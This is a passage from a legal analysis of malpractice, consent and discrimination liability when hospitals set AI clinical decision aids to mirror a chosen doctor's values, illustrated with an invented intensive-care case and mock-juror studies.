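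If most hospitals bought the same aid and left its values at the default, those purchasing decisions alone could make the default the standard of care under a pure custom test. Under the restatement, a patient could argue that doctors themselves did not regard the resulting care as competent. Peters quotes a supporting comment to section 5, under which a doctor cannot defend poor care by showing that many others provide it too if common practice falls below what the profession itself considers competent.

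Clinical guidelines also help defendants more than claimants. In Hall's example, a doctor tells a low-risk patient that she does not need a mammogram every year, in line with a national task force that recommends one every two years. The task force's guideline can be enough to support a finding that the doctor was not negligent. If the patient shows only that the American Cancer Society recommends yearly screening, she has not proved negligence, because more than one approach may be acceptable. A hospital probably could not use its own policy of following Dr A in the same way. The restatement gives guidelines this weight because they reflect the collective opinion of an authoritative body, and a committee's choice of one colleague does not.

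### Where the patient decides

Since Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board (2015), British doctors have not been allowed to make a value choice for a patient by withholding a serious risk. In that case, a small woman with diabetes was expecting a large baby, and there was a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her doctor didn't mention the risk because she thought the woman would then ask for a caesarean, and that caesareans were not in mothers' interests. The shoulders did get stuck, and the boy was born with severe disabilities. The Supreme Court held that the doctor should have disclosed the risk, and that it was no defence that other doctors supported her silence.

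A doctor must now take reasonable care to make the patient aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The doctor in Montgomery knew the facts but was negligent because she let her own view of caesareans decide what she told the patient.

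The UK Supreme Court held in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) that the Bolam test determines which treatments are reasonable alternatives, a rule that favours doctors. A cardiologist did not offer anti-inflammatory drugs to a man who might have had pericarditis, inflammation around the heart, because the diagnosis was unclear and he told her he had no pain. He died the day after he left hospital. Experts disagreed about whether to prescribe the drugs to a patient without pain, and the family argued that the doctor should at least have told him about them. The court rejected the claim.

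The judges gave an example with ten possible treatments, each of which some responsible doctors would consider. If the treating doctor judges only four to be reasonable, and a responsible body of opinion supports that judgment, the doctor must explain those four but need not mention the other six. The doctor must also explain the option of no treatment if that is reasonable.

The family's lawyers had argued that a doctor's view of clinical suitability contains a value judgment that the patient may disagree with. That fairly describes many such decisions, but the court treated narrowing the options as an exercise of professional skill. It added that doctors may not simply present the options they prefer. In the same case, the Scottish appeal court had similarly distinguished rejecting a treatment that is not indicated from taking over "a decision more properly left to the patient".

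A value setting can make this distinction less clear. An aid that weighs survival as heavily as Dr A does might rank comfort care so low that it never appears on the screen. A doctor who considers comfort care and rejects it on clinical grounds can rely on McCulloch, but one who never thinks of it because the software left it out has a weaker case. A court might still excuse the omission if responsible doctors would have ruled out comfort care for that patient.

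American states are divided on which information is material, and so must be disclosed to patients. Kohn (2024), in *Informed Consent in the New Restatement on Medical Malpractice*, explains that the restatement accepts both tests in use. In patient-centred states, a provider must disclose what a reasonable person in the patient's position would likely consider significant in deciding whether to consent. In provider-centred states, the provider must disclose what competent providers of the same type would share. In both, providers must also share information they know the patient reasonably wants and answer relevant questions truthfully. Kohn criticises the restatement for treating the two tests as equally sound, because she thinks the provider-centred test undermines the purpose of consent, which is to let patients decide for themselves.

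### Does the patient have to be told whose values the aid follows?

The case for disclosure is strongest in American states that use a patient-centred test. That test covers information in general, and a patient choosing between aggressive treatment and comfort care might well want to know that the recommendation reflects the preferences of a doctor who favours long trials of treatment. Montgomery supports a similar argument in Britain, because the court recognised that a patient's decision may depend on non-medical considerations. Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making*, assume that patients should ideally be able to accept or refuse the use of AI, which they cannot do if nobody mentions it.

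There are also good arguments against a duty to disclose value settings. The British duty covers the risks of treatment and the reasonable alternatives, not how the doctor arrived at a recommendation. Doctors do not have to disclose their religion, their attitude to risk or which colleagues they consulted, though any of these may influence their advice. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that a patient's right to choose between treatments does not clearly extend to the tools a clinician uses. In a provider-centred state, a claimant would need evidence that competent doctors disclose value settings, and such evidence is unlikely to exist because the practice is so new. The judges in McCulloch also worried about making the doctor's task too complex.

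The comparison with a doctor's private attitudes is imperfect. A doctor may not know how much her temperament affects her advice, but a hospital that selects Dr A's values from a menu does so knowingly. The hospital also applies those values to every patient in the unit, so a patient who asks a second doctor on the same ward may get advice shaped by the same values.

A general duty to disclose the setting seems unlikely under current law. If a doctor explains every reasonable option and its risks, patients can apply their own values, and the aid's values matter much less. The setting becomes important when it hides an option, but the patient's better complaint would then be that the doctor failed to offer a reasonable alternative. If a patient directly asks why the computer recommended surgery, however, an American doctor should not conceal the setting, at least if a court would regard the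 question as relevant to the treatment.

Even where a duty to disclose exists, it may fall on someone who lacks the information. Hall's *Adaptation of Tort Law to Modern Health Care Delivery* explains that American courts generally place the duty to obtain consent on the treating physician and absolve the hospital, a position Hall calls retrograde. In England, the Court of Appeal held in Duce v Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust (2018) that clinicians need not warn of a risk they could not reasonably have known about. If the committee never told Dr B that the aid was set to mirror Dr A, a claim that Dr B should have disclosed this to the patient would probably fail on similar reasoning.

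### Choices that nobody may make

Some weightings are unlawful even if the whole profession supports them. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars health programmes that receive federal money from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule that applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools", meaning any tool, automated or not, that a provider uses to support clinical decisions. An aid with a value setting fits this definition. Since May 2025, providers have had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use these characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination.

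In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the wider rule insofar as they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The ruling left in place the duties on decision tools concerning race, age and disability. If the department later weakened or withdrew those duties, the statute would still ban discrimination, but hospitals would no longer be specifically told to look for it in their tools.

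A value setting is most likely to break these rules in how it treats disability. Another 2024 rule, under section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, forbids providers from denying or limiting treatment because they believe a disabled person's life is worth less. It also restricts the use of measures that discount extra years of life because the patient is disabled. Kohane's instruction to decide by quality-adjusted life years was harmless in an experiment with simulated patients, but a hospital that used it to ration intensive care could break the rule. In its usual form, the measure gives a year with a disability less weight than a year in full health. The rule allows providers to withhold treatment that is not clinically appropriate for the individual. An aid may therefore consider a disability that makes a treatment less likely to work, but it may not treat the patient's survival as less valuable.

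Regulators have already enforced this distinction against a written policy. Alabama's emergency plan for rationing ventilators allowed hospitals to deny them to some people with severe intellectual disabilities. The civil rights office of the US Department of Health and Human Services investigated in 2020, and Alabama withdrew the plan. A value setting that produced the same result would be harder to spot, since nobody could find it by reading the policy.

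Individual patients may struggle to win such cases. In 1984 a federal appeals court held that section 504 did not apply to treatment decisions for a newborn with spina bifida. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that claimants cannot recover damages for emotional distress under section 504 or the Affordable Care Act. A complaint to the regulator may be more useful to many patients than a lawsuit.

The law on age is less clear-cut. The federal Age Discrimination Act permits some reasonable uses of age, and Britain's Equality Act 2010 lets a provider treat adults differently by age if doing so is a proportionate means to a legitimate aim. An aid that uses age to estimate the chance of surviving an operation is fairly easy to defend, but one that values a year of life less because the patient is 82 is much harder to defend. There is no comparable exception for race, so a setting that gave patients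 of one race priority over another would be unlawful whatever the hospital's explanation.

### Casualties in war

The rule for armed conflict is stricter. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949 protects wounded and sick members of the armed forces, including the enemy's. It forbids adverse distinctions based on sex, race, nationality, religion, political opinions or similar criteria, and provides that "only urgent medical reasons will authorize priority in the order of treatment".

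Two of the four attributes in DARPA's programme conflict with Article 12 if a force uses them to decide whom to treat first. Affiliation focus favours the medic's own unit, and membership of a unit is not an urgent medical reason. It also amounts to a distinction by nationality when the other casualty is an enemy. The wording of Article 12 does not support using affiliation even to choose between two equally urgent casualties, and a medic could choose by order of arrival instead.

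Merit focus can also conflict with Article 12. In the scenario from Ravichandran and colleagues, the aid set to high moral desert treated a thief second although his injuries were worse. Article 12 would rule out that choice if the patient were an enemy soldier instead of a thief. The remaining attributes, personal safety and search or stay, are easier to reconcile with the Convention because they do not rank patients by who they are or what they have done.

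None of this makes the research unlawful. A scientist may measure how far medics favour their own unit without asking anyone to act on it, and the results could help a force detect the bias. But if the force deployed an aid that copied a medic's whole profile, it would have to remove or override the affiliation and merit scores, and the aid would no longer fully mirror the medic.

In a civilian hospital, blame is not a protected characteristic, so a merit setting would not automatically be discrimination, but it would still be hard to defend. American emergency departments that take part in Medicare must screen everyone who asks for care and stabilise those with emergencies, whoever caused the injury. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK, tells them not to refuse or delay treatment because they believe a patient's own actions contributed to the condition. An expert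 would therefore have trouble finding a responsible body of opinion that supports treating the thief second. An affiliation setting has the further problem that a preference for one's own community can easily become a preference by race or national origin.

### Copying a respected doctor

The committee in the invented case could not show that its setting is acceptable merely by pointing out that it copied Dr A, whom everyone respects, because respecting a doctor does not mean accepting all of his practices. Colleagues may admire Dr A for his diagnostic skill and still think that he keeps dying patients on ventilators too long. Under Bolam, the court looks for a responsible body of opinion that accepts what the defendant did, and one eminent consultant does not amount to such a body. Section 5 of the American restatement likewise refers to what similar providers regard as competent.

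Bolitho creates a second difficulty. Dr A's support for a practice would be evidence, often persuasive, that it is reasonable, but the reasoning must also hold up for the patient concerned. The cardiologist in McCulloch had visited her patient, examined him and asked about his pain before she decided against the drugs. Dr A never saw the 82-year-old. The aid applied preferences he had expressed about other people, possibly in test scenarios written by a software company. If the patient had an unusual combination of illnesses, the recommendation might be one that no doctor, including Dr A, had considered or approved.

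Even so, the committee's argument has some practical force. A doctor whom colleagues respect is more likely than a random one to hold views that others share, and in many cases the hospital could find independent experts to support the recommendation. The legal support would then come from those experts, and it would be equally strong if the committee had chosen Dr A at random.

### The intensive-care patient

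Dr B's decision to give full treatment would probably pass the professional test in both countries. Beil and colleagues found that some intensivists would continue treating a very old patient past the point where others would have considered limiting treatment, so Dr B could expect to find experts who would support the decision. Those experts would need to explain why the possible benefit justified the burden for this patient, and could not rely only on the aid's recommendation.

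Dr B is more open to challenge over the patient's own wishes. The patient could not take part in the decision, but that does not entitle Dr A to make it. In England, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires the decision-maker to act in the patient's best interests, consider the patient's past wishes, beliefs and values, and consult the family where practicable. In the United States, a relative or other surrogate usually decides, and Kohn notes that under the model law on health-care decisions, surrogates must follow the patient's wishes so far as they can learn them. If nobody could be reached that night and the records did not show what the patient wanted, Dr B could lawfully start emergency treatment and return to the question in the morning.

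The law differs if the patient refused such treatment in advance. Kohn gives the example of Mary, who refused resuscitation in an advance directive and whose doctor resuscitates her without consulting it. Under the American restatement on intentional torts, this is battery (unlawful physical contact), though some New York decisions treat similar facts as negligence. Either way, it would not help the doctor that a responsible colleague would have wanted her to live. An aid that immediately gives an answer based on Dr A's preferences might make a busy doctor less likely to look for the directive.

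A discrimination claim looks weak on these facts, because the aid recommended more treatment for an old and seriously ill person. The claim would be stronger if the committee had chosen a colleague who favours comfort care. The hospital would then need to show that the aid advised against intensive care because the treatment was unlikely to help the patient, or because the patient would not have wanted it. If the colleague thought that people over 80 had already had their share of life, the aid would apply that view to every patient over 80.

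## Who answers when a clinician follows or overrides the aid?

Dr B made the final decision about the 82-year-old, so a claim would probably start with Dr B whether or not that decision matched the aid's advice. In principle, the care the patient received matters much more to a court than what a computer recommended. But experiments with mock jurors suggest that ordinary people are harder on a doctor who went against the computer's recommendation.

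### Four combinations

The legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen analysed this problem for American law using an imaginary cancer patient. An AI recommends either the standard dose of a drug or a non-standard one, and the doctor follows or overrides it. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, later turned the example into an experiment. If the patient comes to harm, the traditional rules lead to roughly these results:

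| | Doctor follows | Doctor overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Aid recommends standard care | Usually not negligent | Open to a claim, because the patient received non-standard care |
| Aid recommends non-standard care | Open to a claim, and the aid's advice is a weak defence | Usually not negligent, even if the aid was right |

In every case the result depends on the care given, so a cautious doctor would use the aid mainly to confirm what she already planned to do. A doctor who overrides good but unusual advice could end up in a worse position if following such advice becomes normal practice, although the respectable-minority rule would protect her for some time.

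The table applies when only one of the two treatments is standard. For the 82-year-old, full treatment and comfort care are probably both standard, so Dr B could follow or override the aid without being negligent, provided Dr B has taken proper account of the patient's own wishes.

### Must a doctor defer to a better machine?

In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau predict that doctors will eventually lose much of this freedom in diagnosis. They argue that once machines have demonstrably better success rates in a specialty, malpractice law will require doctors to use them. A doctor who overrides a machine that does significantly better on its own would then take "a terrible malpractice risk".

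Froomkin and colleagues want the standard of care to require meaningful human participation, even though this would cost more. They argue that if doctors stop making diagnoses, fewer will learn how, and future systems will be trained mostly on cases that earlier systems decided. Errors could then persist because nobody would be trying anything else.

Their premise looks stronger now than it did in 2019. According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in JAMA argues that where AI alone consistently beats humans alone, it also beats the two working together.

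Berz argues that better average accuracy does not by itself create a duty to defer. An AI that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor, and it may do worse for patients who were rare in its training data. A claimant would have to show that the AI's superiority was decisive for that doctor and that patient. Berz would expect a doctor to follow an AI only if its use is lawful, it suits the patient, the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it made the recommendation, and it has been endorsed by a body such as NICE, which evaluates treatments for the NHS. If these conditions are met, a doctor who departs from the advice needs a reason based on evidence, not just general unease about computers.

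Both sides accept that a duty to use AI could arise, but they disagree about whether a better success rate is enough to create one. Berz's answer fits the current legal tests better, because English and American courts both ask what competent professionals accept, and a success rate changes that only once professionals act on it. Her point about the individual doctor would be weaker if a hospital's records showed that the doctor's overrides usually made outcomes worse.

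Both arguments assume that people agree on what counts as success. They do when the task is to detect a tumour, which is either there or not. For the 82-year-old, an aid set to Dr A's values will look better if success means survival, while one set to the values of a colleague who favours comfort care will look better if success means avoiding a long and painful decline. Nobody can show that Dr A's values are more accurate than Dr B's, so a duty to defer to superior accuracy could not apply to them. Berz's article also leaves out generative AI, the type used in most of the research on value settings, so applying her conditions to such an aid requires a further inference.

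If the aid has a good record on prognosis, however, Dr B would need a reason to reject its factual estimates. Suppose, with invented figures, that it gives the patient a 30% chance of leaving hospital alive and predicts severe disability for two-thirds of survivors, so her chance of surviving without severe disability is 10%. Dr B could accept these figures and still think that a 10% chance does not justify the treatment. An aid that displays only "full treatment recommended" makes it hard to accept the figures without also accepting Dr A's view that they justify treatment.

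### How mock jurors judge the doctor

Tobia and colleagues ran their experiment in March 2020 with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults. Each participant read one version of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI to recommend doses. The standard dose was 900 mg every three weeks and the non-standard one was 4,500 mg. In every version, the AI recommended one of these doses, the doctor followed or overrode the recommendation, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. The researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the story, which left 1,356.

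Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. The average ratings below are grouped by the dose the patient received and whether the AI had recommended it. Higher numbers mean participants found the decision more reasonable.

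| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Non-standard dose, AI agreed | Non-standard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

Participants generally rated doctors higher for providing standard care and for following the AI. The standard-dose columns come closest to Dr B's position, because the patient received standard care in both and only the AI's advice differed. In 2020 Americans rated the doctor 1.22 points lower for going against the AI. By 2023 the difference was 0.42 points, and among the German physicians it was 0.24, which could easily be chance in a group of that size. Neither study included a doctor without an AI, so neither shows whether having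 an aid protects a doctor against a claim.

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues studied how mock jurors judge radiologists who miss something that an AI caught. The study had more than 1,300 participants, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one case the radiologist missed a brain bleed that caused irreversible damage, and in the other a lung cancer that killed the patient. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that when the AI had flagged the problem, 72.9% of mock jurors sided with the patient over the bleed and 78.7% over the cancer. They sided with the patient less often when the AI had also found nothing wrong. Bernstein warns that missing a problem could be worse for a radiologist when an AI caught it than when no AI was used.

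Fewer jurors sided against the radiologist when the researchers told them how often the AI was wrong. A screening example from Berz shows why that information matters. Suppose 1% of women have breast cancer, and a test catches 90% of the cancers but gives a false alarm for 9% of healthy women. Among 10,000 women, the test correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 891, so more than nine out of ten positive results are false alarms. A juror who knows only that the test catches 90% of cancers will probably find it much harder to understand why a doctor would doubt a positive result.

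In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein's group then tested whether the radiologist's working method makes a difference. The 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result visible. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. About 75% of participants (106 of 142) sided with the patient after the single reading, compared with 53% (74 of 140) after the double reading. The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so participants were responding to the extra care. AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, notes that nobody yet knows whether reading twice would help a radiologist when the AI also misses the problem.

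These experiments are only a rough guide to real trials. Participants judged short written stories, and Tobia and colleagues point out that real jurors would hear experts from both sides. Most claims settle, but what the parties expect from a jury affects the settlement. In England a judge decides clinical negligence claims, so the German physicians' ratings may be as relevant there as the American public's.

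The bigger limitation for value settings is that somebody turned out to be right in every story. The bleed and the tumour were real, and in the dosing experiments every doctor who overrode the AI rejected advice that turned out to be better. None of these studies tested a disagreement about values, and none of the court decisions discussed so far depended on one between a doctor and an aid. Tacconelli and colleagues used simulated cases partly because there have been too few real negligence cases about medical AI of any kind.

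### Why the blame tends to reach the clinician

In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) draw on research into other partly automated systems, where the nearest human operator can take most of the blame for a failure of the whole system. They worry that clinicians will likewise be held liable for harms they could do little to prevent.

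Johns Hopkins researchers offered an explanation in a 2025 opinion article in JAMA Health Forum: people assume the human operator controls how the technology is used, so, in a line Bettelheim quotes, "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator". They noted that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than the AI's vendor, the health system that adopted it or the regulators. Christopher Myers, one of the researchers, told Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) that AI risks placing an "almost superhuman" burden on doctors.

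Contracts can have the same effect. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer avoided liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, says that healthcare providers are still the liable party in most American states. Doctors' organisations are lobbying to change this.

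A value setting makes the mismatch between blame and control worse. A radiologist who disagrees with an AI can at least look at the scan again. Dr B controls the final decision but not the setting, and may not know it exists.

If doctors come to see overriding the aid as dangerous, more of them will follow it to protect themselves. Bernstein expects radiologists to respond by ordering unnecessary scans. In intensive care, the equivalent could be starting aggressive treatment because the aid advised it. Dr A's preferences would then spread through the unit without anyone deciding that they should. Over time, fewer doctors might practise the alternative, and those who still did would find it harder to cite a responsible body of opinion in their defence. This is speculation, but it resembles the loss of variety that Froomkin and colleagues fear in diagnosis.

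### Dr B accepts the advice

Suppose Dr B follows the aid, the patient survives with severe disability, and the family sues. Dr B's best defence is still that competent intensivists would also have treated the patient, and the aid's recommendation would add little to it. Berz would regard relying on a NICE-endorsed tool as reasonable on the face of it, but an endorsement of the software would not normally cover a local committee's decision to make it mirror Dr A's values.

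Dr B is more vulnerable after accepting the recommendation without thinking about it. The family could argue that any reasonable doctor would have considered comfort care. If the court agreed, it would probably ask, as the House of Lords did in Bolitho, what the doctor would have done with proper care. If Dr B would have treated the patient anyway, and competent colleagues support that choice, the lack of thought made no difference and the claim should fail. If Dr B would have chosen comfort care, following the aid changed what happened to the patient, so the family would have a better case on causation. They would still have to persuade the court that her survival counts as damage.

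A doctor who follows the aid despite privately disagreeing with it may therefore be in a worse legal position than one who agrees with it. Dr B could have to defend a decision that Dr B never believed in, even if deferring to Dr A's values felt safe.

### Dr B rejects the advice

Now suppose Dr B overrides the aid and gives comfort care, and the patient dies that night. If responsible colleagues would have done the same and Dr B took proper account of the patient's wishes, the legal defence is about as strong as before. But a jury might see it differently, because the patient died after a doctor refused to give treatment that a computer had recommended.

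Unlike the missed brain bleed, which proved the radiologist wrong, this death proves nothing about Dr B's judgment. Both Dr B and the aid expected the patient to die without intensive treatment. They disagreed about whether the treatment was worth what it would put her through. Jurors may still treat the death as evidence that the aid was right. When a patient survives with severe disability after full treatment, the outcome is less likely to look like a mistake by the aid. Hindsight may therefore make aids that lean towards treatment look better.

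Dr B's lawyer would want the jury to know that the hospital had set the aid to copy Dr A, and that the aid would have advised comfort care if the committee had picked someone else. Knowing this might reduce the aid's influence on jurors, as the error rates did in Bernstein's study. Researchers could test this with a case in which respectable experts support both options, telling only half the participants about the value setting.

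### What Dr B should write down

The double-reading study suggests that, as a simple precaution, Dr B could record a provisional view before looking at the recommendation. The record would show that Dr B made an independent judgment and help a court decide what Dr B would have done without the aid. It would not always help Dr B, since a note favouring comfort care followed by an unexplained decision to treat would help the family. Bernstein and his co-author Sheppard also stressed careful documentation in an interview with AJMC.

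A useful note would separate the facts from the values. If Dr B overrides the aid, it might read: "Accept aid's survival estimate. Aid is set to Dr A's priorities and advises full treatment. Daughter says patient has repeatedly refused long-term ventilation. Comfort care started after discussion with her." If Dr B follows the aid, it might read: "Comfort care considered. Patient's wishes unknown and family not reachable tonight. Starting treatment to allow time to find out. Review at 9 a.m." Both notes give reasons specific to this patient, and experts could defend them without defending Dr A's general outlook.

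Missing records can count against whoever should have kept them. Berz cites Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co, in which the court viewed the claimant's evidence more favourably because the employer had failed to carry out compulsory noise measurements. In Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan, the court did not draw the inference the claimant wanted from a missing call log, because nobody had a duty to keep it. Doctors clearly have a duty to record their clinical decisions. It is less clear that an English hospital must record which value setting was active on a given night, though Berz thinks courts may be sceptical of a party that uses an opaque system and keeps no account of how it worked.

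The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. A patient in England usually has three years to bring a claim, so a hospital that kept logs only for the European minimum could have deleted them before it learned of a claim.

When there is time, Dr B could also get help with the disagreement. Berz suggests extending the methods hospitals already use for disputes about a patient's best interests, such as peer review and ethics consultation. For a disagreement about values, the second opinion should come from someone other than Dr A, and running the aid again with the same setting would add almost nothing. Berz doubts that patients can settle a diagnostic disagreement between a doctor and an AI. But a patient who can take part is the best person to settle a disagreement about what her life and comfort are worth.

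### When Dr B is also the chosen person

Suppose instead that the committee had set the aid to mirror Dr B. If the committee had told Dr B about the setting, Dr B could not claim to be unaware of whose values the aid followed. If Dr B accepted the recommendation, a jury might think the AI had independently confirmed the doctor's judgment. But the confirmation would be independent only for the factual part, such as the patient's chance of survival. A careful lawyer for the family would point out that the aid agreed with Dr B on values because somebody had built it to.

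Overriding the aid would also be more awkward. The family's lawyer could produce Dr B's answers to the test scenarios and ask why Dr B had abandoned those values when treating this patient. Dr B could reply that the aid might have copied the values badly, as the models in Kohane's study did with his, or that the scenarios might have left out something important about the patient. Dr B might also have changed their mind since answering them. None of these replies suggests negligence, because a doctor's duty is to treat the patient with reasonable care, which does not require consistency with a questionnaire.

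## Is whoever chose the setting liable, and is the person it copies?

Dr B treated the patient but had no say in whose values the aid would follow. A hospital committee made that choice, so a family that could not prove negligence by Dr B would probably bring a claim against the hospital. A hospital can be liable for the negligence of its staff and for its own failures as an organisation. Either kind of liability might cover the committee's choice, but this is an inference.

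### Liability for the staff

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for its employees' negligence in the course of their work. NHS trusts employ their consultants, so an English family would normally sue the trust rather than Dr B. Many American hospital doctors are independent contractors, and the hospital is not automatically liable for their negligence. It may still be liable if it presented the doctor as one of its own and the patient relied on that, though states differ on how much reliance the patient must prove.

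In either country, a vicarious liability claim needs a negligent human. If competent colleagues would support what Dr B did, the hospital isn't vicariously liable for Dr B. It can't be vicariously liable for the aid either, because software cannot be negligent. The family could argue that the committee's members were careless employees, but they would have to show that people who never met the patient owed her a duty. Relying on the hospital's own duty to her would be simpler.

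### The hospital's own duty

Pennsylvania's Supreme Court set out a widely cited version of that duty in Thompson v Nason Hospital (1991). A hospital must maintain safe equipment, select and retain competent doctors, oversee those who practise there, and adopt and enforce adequate rules for patient care. The patient must also show that the hospital knew, or should have known, about the problem that caused the harm.

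English hospitals must likewise run a reasonably safe system. In Bull v Devon Area Health Authority, a second twin suffered brain damage after a long delay in getting an obstetrician from another site. The Court of Appeal held the authority liable for its arrangements for summoning doctors.

A hospital can therefore be negligent even when the treating doctor was not. Suppose the committee never told the intensive care staff that the aid mirrored Dr A. Dr B might reasonably have taken the recommendation for a neutral summary of the evidence, while the hospital had no good reason for not telling the staff. But courts are unlikely to require a hospital to supervise every recommendation as the aid makes it, since they have rarely required hospitals to supervise even human doctors that closely.

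### Credentialing, protocol or equipment?

The committee might say that it had already checked Dr A when the hospital appointed him. American hospitals review doctors' competence and records before allowing them to practise there, and usually repeat the review every two years. In Johnson v Misericordia Community Hospital (1981), Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld a hospital's liability for appointing a surgeon without properly investigating his history, which included restrictions at other hospitals. The court judged the hospital against the care an average hospital would have taken.

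This comparison helps the committee up to a point. Dr A is competent, and hospitals don't normally turn doctors away for favouring long trials of treatment. But credentialing allows Dr A to treat patients he has examined and leaves his colleagues free to practise differently, while the aid applies an approximation of his preferences to the whole unit. A hospital that took the comparison seriously would check how accurately the aid reflects his preferences before using it, and again whenever the developer changed the model. Few hospitals have had to do this, so it is hard to say what an average one does.

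Choosing a setting resembles adopting a treatment protocol, since both decide in advance how staff should approach a type of patient. A hospital has to be able to defend what its protocol contains, and the reputation of Dr A, the person the setting copies, would not be enough. The setting is harder to defend than a written protocol because staff can read a protocol and object to it, while a menu entry with Dr A's name on it contains no rule for them to examine.

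The law is harsher when a protocol displaces the treating doctor's judgment. In Muse v Charter Hospital (1995), a psychiatric hospital discharged a 16-year-old with depression and suicidal thoughts soon after his insurance ran out, although his doctor wanted him to stay longer. He later took a fatal overdose. North Carolina's Court of Appeals upheld a verdict against the hospital because its policy of requiring doctors to discharge patients when their insurance expired interfered with medical judgment. The case is one of the closest precedents for holding an institution liable for a choice between values, since the hospital had put payment ahead of continued treatment.

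It is still quite different from the invented case, in which Dr B was free to reject the recommendation and the committee wanted to copy a respected colleague, not to save money. The comparison would be much closer if the hospital had disciplined doctors for overriding the aid, or had chosen Dr A's setting because a long intensive-care stay brought in more revenue.

In England, a patient might be able to challenge a rigid setting before it caused any injury. NHS bodies may adopt policies on treatment, but they must give real consideration to individual circumstances. In R v North West Lancashire Health Authority, ex parte A (1999), the Court of Appeal quashed decisions refusing to fund gender reassignment surgery because the authority's policy allowed exceptions in theory but amounted in practice to a blanket refusal. That case concerned funding, so it would be weak support for a challenge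 to an aid that only gives advice. It would be more relevant if the hospital made the aid's recommendation binding.

The hospital might prefer to describe the decision aid as equipment it bought. In Parker v St Vincent Hospital, which concerned defective jaw implants, New Mexico's Court of Appeals refused to hold a hospital strictly liable for the design of a product that the treating doctor had selected. The court left open whether the hospital had a duty to investigate the implants' safety, but it doubted the value of such a duty if hospitals would only repeat the federal regulator's work with less data.

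That reasoning would help a hospital accused of failing to find a hidden flaw in the developer's model. It would help much less with the value setting, because the committee chose that itself. No regulator is likely to have looked at Dr A, so a hospital that asked whether Dr A's preferences suited its own patients would not be repeating a regulator's work.

Stanford HAI describes Ambrose v St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta, in which patients alleged that a hospital had harmed them by failing to update a surgical microscope's software. They could sue for ordinary negligence instead of medical malpractice because the software managed administrative functions. A family might also try suing for ordinary negligence if an update reset the aid's values and nobody noticed. The committee's original choice of Dr A looks more like a medical judgment, so a court would probably apply malpractice rules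 to it.

Choosing the aid's values is most like adopting a protocol, because the family would be complaining about what the hospital asked its staff to consider right. For the 82-year-old, the hospital could probably defend full treatment as one respectable approach. It would have more trouble if it had never tested how the aid handled such patients, had hidden the setting from staff, or had made the aid difficult to override.

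### Insurers and their cost rules

An insurer's rules can determine whether treatment continues, even though the insurer treats no one. In Wickline v State of California (1986), a doctor asked California's public insurance programme for eight more days in hospital for a woman recovering from surgery. The programme approved four, she went home, and surgeons later amputated her leg. The court found the state not liable, largely because her doctors had discharged her without protesting. But it said payers can be accountable when defects in the design or operation of their cost controls lead to medically inappropriate decisions.

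Another California court went further in Wilson v Blue Cross of Southern California (1990). A man with depression killed himself after his insurer refused to pay for the longer hospital stay his doctor had recommended. The court held that the insurer could face trial if its refusal was a substantial factor in his death, even though a doctor had signed the discharge.

These cases support holding whoever chose a value setting accountable when that party controls the money. But the US Supreme Court ruled in Aetna Health v Davila (2004) that federal law on employee benefits displaces many such claims against employer health plans, so patients with the same injury can have different remedies depending on who arranged their insurance.

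### The dispute over nH Predict

The closest ongoing dispute about priorities built into software is Estate of Lokken v UnitedHealth Group, a proposed class action filed in Minnesota in November 2023. It concerns nH Predict, a program that compares a patient with similar earlier patients to estimate how much care the patient will need after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs are people who had Medicare Advantage plans, a private alternative to federal Medicare insurance, or the estates of such people.

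Gene Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* that the insurer covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors, regardless of what the treating physician recommended, and threatened to fire employees who did not follow it.

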